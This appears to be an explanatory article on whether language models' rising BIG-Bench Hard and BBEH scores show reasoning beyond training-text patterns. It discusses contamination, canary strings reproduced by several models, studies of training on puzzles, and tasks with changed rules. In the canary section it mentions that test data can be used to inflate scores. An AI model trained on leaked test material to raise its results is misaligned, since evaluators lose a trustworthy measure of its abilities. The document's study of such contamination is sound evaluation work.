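There is no human figure to compare with the 92.4 per cent for complete families. If people's errors were independent, a person who is right 90.8 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since people's mistakes presumably cluster too, and someone who looks carefully at a picture of mugs should count them correctly every time, but this has not been measured. Measuring it would require the same people to answer all four versions of a question four times each, with enough time between attempts that they couldn't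 just repeat their earlier answers.

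## Judging whether success shows more than patterns from training text

In 2022 the best reported models trailed the average human rater on every BBH task, and by mid-2024 leading models scored above 90 per cent. Some people take a rise like this as a sign that language models have begun to do more than repeat patterns from their training text. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The problems in the hard subset are rare in training text.
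2. Models that had absorbed that text failed them.
3. Later models succeed.
4. The success therefore reflects a capacity beyond repeating patterns.

Researchers have defended and attacked parts of this argument. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that chain-of-thought prompting improved results on BIG-bench's hardest tasks, which many people had taken as a sign of human-like reasoning. They doubted that explanation because worked examples with invalid reasoning helped almost as much as valid ones. By contrast, *SUPERNOVA* describes a small model that went from zero to substantial scores on several BBEH tasks after extra training, and concludes that the training drew out reasoning beyond the original model's capabilities. Neither work measures how rare the problems are in training text, though the argument assumes they are rare.

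### What "repeating a pattern" could mean

The phrase covers several quite different things. Take word sorting as an example:

| What the model may have learned | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The sorted version of one particular list | A new list |
| How to put any list in alphabetical order | A changed alphabet |
| How to sort by whatever order the prompt gives | A task that isn't sorting |

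A model in the top row has memorised an answer, and few people would call that reasoning. A model in the middle row applies a memorised procedure to new inputs, as a person does in long division, and whether that counts as reasoning is partly a matter of definition. A claim that a model does "more than repeat patterns" can be tested only if it specifies which of these behaviours it rules out.

### Are the problems rare?

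Many of the exact questions were probably rare in training text in 2022. If a program picks ten words from a vocabulary of 5,000, it can produce about 10³⁷ different lists, so any one of them is almost certain to be new. But sorting, adding and counting are common in ordinary text, and success shows more than patterns from training text only if the skills were rare there as well as the questions.

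Suzgun and colleagues chose tasks because models failed them, not because the tasks were rare in training text, so checking step 1 requires a search of that text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched large text collections for documents that contain all parts of a test question. It used exact matching, which misses slightly reworded copies that a model could still exploit. Searching for a kind of problem is even harder, because a series of swaps might appear as a card trick, a dance or a few lines of computer code, with no words in common.

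Even if the questions were rare in 2022, they are no longer rare, because BBH has been public since then, along with its answers and worked examples. Papers about the benchmark also keep reprinting its questions online, and Kearns, for instance, includes several. A model trained in 2024 could have been trained on two years of this material, which didn't exist when the models that first failed BBH were trained.

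### The canary string and what it has revealed

BIG-bench's organisers expected their test files to end up in training data, so they included a canary string to help prevent this. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that has no reason to appear anywhere else. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), every BIG-bench task contains one. Developers can search their training text for the string and remove any document that contains it. People outside the company can also check a finished model by asking it to produce the string. The string has 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, so a model that gets it right must have learned it from somewhere.

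The marker protects the test only if developers look for it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it does not stop a developer who wants to use the test data to raise a score. The marker also offers no protection when a page copies the questions but leaves it out.

The first well-known failure involved GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed in the model's 2023 technical report that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training set, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog post that relays other people's tests, reports that GPT-4-base, the version without later training as an assistant, could reproduce the canary string, as could Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also reports that GPT-4-base recalled large portions of the code for several of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested, including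 one on simple arithmetic and one on social bias.

More recent models reproduce the string too. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, does so reliably, and infers that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. A follow-up, *reasons to care about canary strings*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces the string too.

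That inference about Google is open to question. In a comment on the follow-up post, someone who claims direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google tries to remove any text that contains benchmark questions, instead of filtering by canary string. If so, an article that quotes the string but no questions would stay in the training text, and Gemini could have learned the string from it. The commenter thinks this filter is stronger than a search for the string, but would prefer to use both.

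A model that produces the canary string has trained on text containing it, which may or may not have been a test file. GPT-4-base's recall of task code is stronger evidence that it trained on test files, because an article about canary strings is unlikely to include long stretches of code. But the tasks named in the post are not among the 23 in BBH, and a model that has memorised a task's code may not have memorised its answers. A model that fails to produce the string may still have trained on test files, because the copies may have lacked the string or the model may not have memorised it.

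None of this shows how many points contamination adds to a BBH score. On other tests, the effect can be large. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems published before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. If the recent problems were of similar difficulty, most of GPT-4's apparent skill on the older ones came from memorization.

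### What the earlier failures proved

For much of BBH, the 2022 results contradict step 2's assumption that failure proves a capacity was missing. Codex beat the average human rater on 17 tasks with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with five without it. So on at least 12 tasks, the same model with the same training text failed with one prompt and succeeded with another.

This is also evidence against the simplest form of memorisation. If Codex had stored the answers, it should have produced them when asked for the answer alone. A model that succeeds only after writing out intermediate steps is more likely to be following a procedure. It may still have learned that procedure from training text, which puts Codex in the middle row of the word-sorting table.

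The phrase "that text" in step 2 is also a problem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Codex trained on different text. Later models differ from those of 2022 in size and training method too, so comparing them can't show which change caused the improvement. A better comparison is to test one model before and after a known course of extra training.

### Practising on generated puzzles

*ReSyn* made such a comparison. Its researchers wanted to know whether a model could get better at reasoning by practising on a large variety of puzzles that a program can mark. They produced the puzzles almost entirely by machine:

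1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at one problem from each part of BBH, and some from another reasoning test called KOR-Bench, and suggested topic keywords. The researchers added more keywords about algorithms.
2. For each keyword, Claude wrote several small programs. Each program generates puzzles of one kind at five levels of difficulty and checks the answers.
3. Further checks removed faulty programs and those whose difficulty setting made no clear difference. This left 418.
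4. The programs generated about 16,000 puzzles, and a model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct practised on them. The training rewarded it whenever it gave a correct answer in the required format.

The researchers argue that leakage is unlikely because the keywords are only one or two words long. This is a reasonable argument that the questions weren't copied, but the keywords include "Dyck Words" (correctly closed strings of brackets), "Lexicographical Order", "Time Scheduling" and "Custom Operators", which all resemble tasks in BBH or BBEH. The model had therefore seen many of the task types before, even though the questions were new to it.

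| | BBH, no worked examples (%) | BBH, three worked examples (%) | BBEH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9 | 70.4 | 11.2 |
| After training | 75.2 | 73.2 | 14.3 |
| Always the commonest answer | | | 13.1 |
| A random answer from the same task | | | 8.8 |

Training on 16,000 puzzles added 9.3 points on BBH when the prompt had no worked examples, but only 2.8 when it had three. Three examples could have given the model much of what it gained from the puzzles. They show how to approach a type of question and how to present the answer, and the model probably learned similar things from its training.

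On BBEH, the gain of 3.1 points is about 140 more correct answers out of 4,520. The trained model scored 14.3 per cent, 1.2 points above a program that answers every question in a task with that task's most common answer. The program has an advantage, because finding the most common answer requires the answer key. Still, the model's score is weak evidence for any claim about a general capacity.

Variety seems to have mattered more than repetition. With the total number of puzzles fixed at 16,000, training on 400 kinds gave a BBH score of 75.2 per cent, compared with 69.9 for 100 kinds and 71.2 for 25. Wide practice may build a more general skill, or a set of 400 kinds may be more likely to contain something close to each BBH task. Training again without any puzzles that resemble a BBH task would help to decide between these explanations.

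### Practising on tasks written by people

*SUPERNOVA* takes its training questions from human-written tasks rather than generated puzzles. The tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of some 1,600 language tasks meant to teach models to follow instructions. The researchers took 83 of them, had a language model rewrite them so that a program could mark the answers, and trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on each task separately. For each part of BBEH Mini, they then picked the two training tasks that helped most. These picks, 31 different tasks in all, supplied the final set of 25,000 questions.

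The main test used the BBEH questions that are not in BBEH Mini. These questions were new, which rules out copied answers, but they came from the same 23 tasks that had guided the choice of training material, so the training could still have been tuned to the benchmark.

The larger Qwen3-4B's average pass@8 score rose from 25.8 to 46.8 per cent on 13 tasks that the researchers selected because the gains were large. Under pass@8, a question counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right. The table shows some of these tasks.

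| BBEH task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Boolean Expressions | 5.4 | 56.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 0 | 54.4 |
| Shuffled Objects | 0 | 41.9 |
| Zebra Puzzles | 10.0 | 33.0 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 2.2 | 25.6 |
| Hyperbaton | 0 | 22.2 |

On Shuffled Objects, random guessing among the seven partners would produce at least one right answer in eight attempts on 71 per cent of the questions. The trained model's 41.9 per cent is well below that. The original model's score of zero in eight attempts is even harder to explain, and suggests that it rarely reached an answer at all. The researchers capped replies at 4,096 tokens, so part of the improvement may come from shorter or tidier replies.

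Guessing helps much less on Multistep Arithmetic, where the answer is a number, so the gain there is better evidence of a real improvement. BBEH's version of the task uses invented operators, but the 31 training tasks include one on arithmetic with newly defined operator symbols, so the model had been trained on something similar.

Hyperbaton, which tests adjective order, is more interesting because none of the training tasks seems to cover it. If the gain is real, it must come from something more general. But it could still be due to chance, since a guess with a 3 per cent chance of being right will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 22 per cent of the time.

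The researchers also argue that the model didn't simply learn the test's task types. They measured how closely each training task resembled the BBEH questions, in wording and in meaning, and found that resemblance hardly predicted how much the training helped. The single task that helped most was judging whether a statement supports or undermines a claim, which is not a BBEH task. However, the 83 scores ranged only from 13.9 to 21.5 per cent on 460 questions. Each has a standard error of almost two points, so chance could account for a good part of the spread and hide a link with resemblance.

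Other results in *SUPERNOVA* suggest that the content of a model's training does matter. Two models trained heavily on mathematics and code improved by more than half on a mathematics competition, but their BBEH scores fell by up to 8 per cent. If training on hard problems built one general ability, both scores should have risen.

A model that trains on logic puzzles and then solves new ones has learned something real, as a person would after a month of practice. People who set BBH as a test hoped that its 23 tasks would stand in for reasoning in general. Once developers train on the same kinds of task, a high score still shows competence at those kinds, but it is much weaker evidence of ability at other kinds of reasoning.

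### Tasks with changed rules

A more direct test is to change the rules of a familiar task. A model that has only memorised the old rules should then give wrong answers, unlike one that can follow the new rules. Several BBEH tasks work this way.

#### A different alphabet

Some BBEH Word Sorting questions describe an alphabet in which a few letters have moved. Suppose the letter *e* now comes last, and the words are *bell*, *east*, *bird* and *ball*. The usual order is ball, bell, bird, east. In the new alphabet it is ball, bird, bell, east, because the *e* in *bell* now comes after the *i* in *bird*. A solver who applies the new rule only to first letters will put *bell* before *bird*.

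Kazemi and colleagues describe a reply in which the model stated the new order correctly and then sorted by the old one. It had evidently read the rule, so misunderstanding the question can't explain the mistake. A pattern learned in training seems to have overridden the rule during the sorting.

One reply doesn't show how common this is, but a program could measure this by comparing each wrong answer with the order under the ordinary alphabet. Ten words can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, so an exact match almost certainly means the model returned to the old rule. Wrong answers that don't match would point to mistakes in a long sort.

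#### A different order of adjectives

English speakers say "a big blue wooden chair" and find "a wooden blue big chair" odd, but they usually can't state the rule. On BBH's Hyperbaton task, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the sentence with the usual adjective order 94.8 per cent of the time.

BBEH's version uses an invented variety of English with its own adjective order, which the model has to infer from phrases that are correct in that variety. For example, "blue wooden chair" and "wooden big spoon" show that colour comes before material and material before size, so "blue wooden big chair" is correct and the ordinary English "big blue wooden chair" is wrong. Gemini got 4.5 per cent of these questions right.

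The new task differs from the old one in several ways, so the drop does not prove that Gemini had only memorised English. The model now has to infer the order from incomplete examples and then check a list of options, several of which may be correct. On the old task, a guess was right half the time. A person would surely do worse on the new task too.

A cleaner design would use the same list of options throughout and separately vary whether the order is English or invented and whether the prompt states it or the model must infer it. A drop in accuracy from English to invented order when the prompt states the order in each case would measure how much the familiar rule interferes. A further drop when the model must infer the invented order would measure the added difficulty of inferring it.

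#### Invented operators

The prompts in BBEH's Multistep Arithmetic define each invented operator. Suppose `a ◇ b` means `a − b` if `a` is larger than `b`, and `a × b` otherwise. Then `7 ◇ 3` is 4, so `(7 ◇ 3) ◇ 5` is `4 ◇ 5`, which is 20.

o3-mini (high) can't have scored 73 per cent on this task by recalling memorised results, because the results depend on definitions in the prompt. The score is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could take in an unfamiliar definition and apply it repeatedly. But the definitions combine familiar operations, and exercises with made-up operators already existed, as the training task in *SUPERNOVA* shows, so o3-mini may have learned from earlier text how such exercises work. Even so, it belongs in the bottom row of the word-sorting table for this kind of problem.

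#### Clues that lead nowhere

A zebra puzzle gives clues about a row of people and asks who has which characteristic. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem stand in a row, with Ana at the left end, the tea drinker in the middle, and Ben immediately to the right of the tea drinker. Ben must then be at the right end, so Cem is in the middle and drinks tea. A further clue that Ben does not drink tea would add no information.

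BBEH adds distracting clues to puzzles of this type but keeps the rules the same, so it tests a different habit: assuming that every clue is useful. That is true of most published puzzles, and a solver that has learned the convention may try to use clues that don't help. The distractors also make the puzzle longer. DeepSeek R1's score of 8 per cent is weak evidence about the habit, because unfinished replies probably explain much of the low score.

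#### Why success is more informative than failure

All four tasks share this problem because they are longer than the BBH originals and require more steps. A low score could therefore have causes other than memorisation, which makes it harder to interpret than a high score.

Suppose a model that knows only the ordinary alphabet gets 95 per cent of ordinary sorting questions right and 2 per cent of questions with a changed alphabet, while a model that can follow any stated order gets 95 and 70 per cent. Both models are equally likely to answer an ordinary question correctly, so a correct answer doesn't help tell them apart. With the changed alphabet, a correct answer is 35 times as likely from the second model. A wrong answer is only about three times as likely from the first, and less than that if the second model often runs out of space.

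Gemma 4 31B averaged 74.4 per cent on BBEH, but it could have reached that average while failing all four of these tasks.

### Studies that change only one thing

Some earlier studies come much closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary tasks with versions that follow a different convention, such as addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 and 62 in base 9. The method, number of digits and question length are the same. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the model had understood the new convention.

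Models of that time, including GPT-4, did considerably worse under the unfamiliar conventions, though often better than recitation alone would allow. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. Base 9 isn't perfectly matched to base 10 in difficulty, since people who grew up with base 10 would also slow down, but that difference comes from practice, and the comparison is meant to measure the effect of practice.

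In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the procedure fixed and varied how common the text was. GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A decoder that simply carried out the steps would do equally well on both, because the steps are identical. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

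These results are for models that are now old. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and found large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But o1 still did better on likely text than on unlikely text. Anyone who wants to make the same point about a current model would have to rerun the experiment.

Both studies suggest that a model's success can't be classed simply as "reasoning" or "repeating patterns". GPT-4 could decode some messages that it had almost certainly never seen, but familiarity still affected how often it succeeded. Researchers can measure the size of that effect, and it can shrink from one model to the next.

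### Checking a claim

Someone who claims that a BBH or BBEH score shows more than patterns from training text should be able to answer four questions.

1. **Were the questions fresh?** For the algorithmic tasks a program can generate new questions after a model's training has finished. If the model scores 95 per cent on 250 public questions and 85 per cent on 250 new ones of the same kind, the gap is nearly four times its standard error and contamination is a likely cause. Equal scores would rule out memorised answers but not a memorised procedure.

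2. **Did anyone change the rules?** The new rule should lead to a different answer from the old one on as many questions as possible, and the tester should count how many wrong answers follow the old rule. A separate question should check that the model understood the change.

3. **Were the two versions equally difficult?** They should have the same length, the same number of steps and options, and the same limit on the reply. Giving both versions to people is a useful check. If people's scores fall as much as the model's, the new version is probably just harder.

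4. **What did the model train on?** Developers often don't disclose this. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* looked at 30 language models and found that only nine came with enough published information to judge the overlap between training and test data. A tester can ask when the training text ends, how the developer filtered it, and whether later training included puzzles of the same type. If the model reveals how probable it finds a text, there is also a statistical check. A model that has never seen the test file should have no preference for the published order of its questions over a shuffled one.
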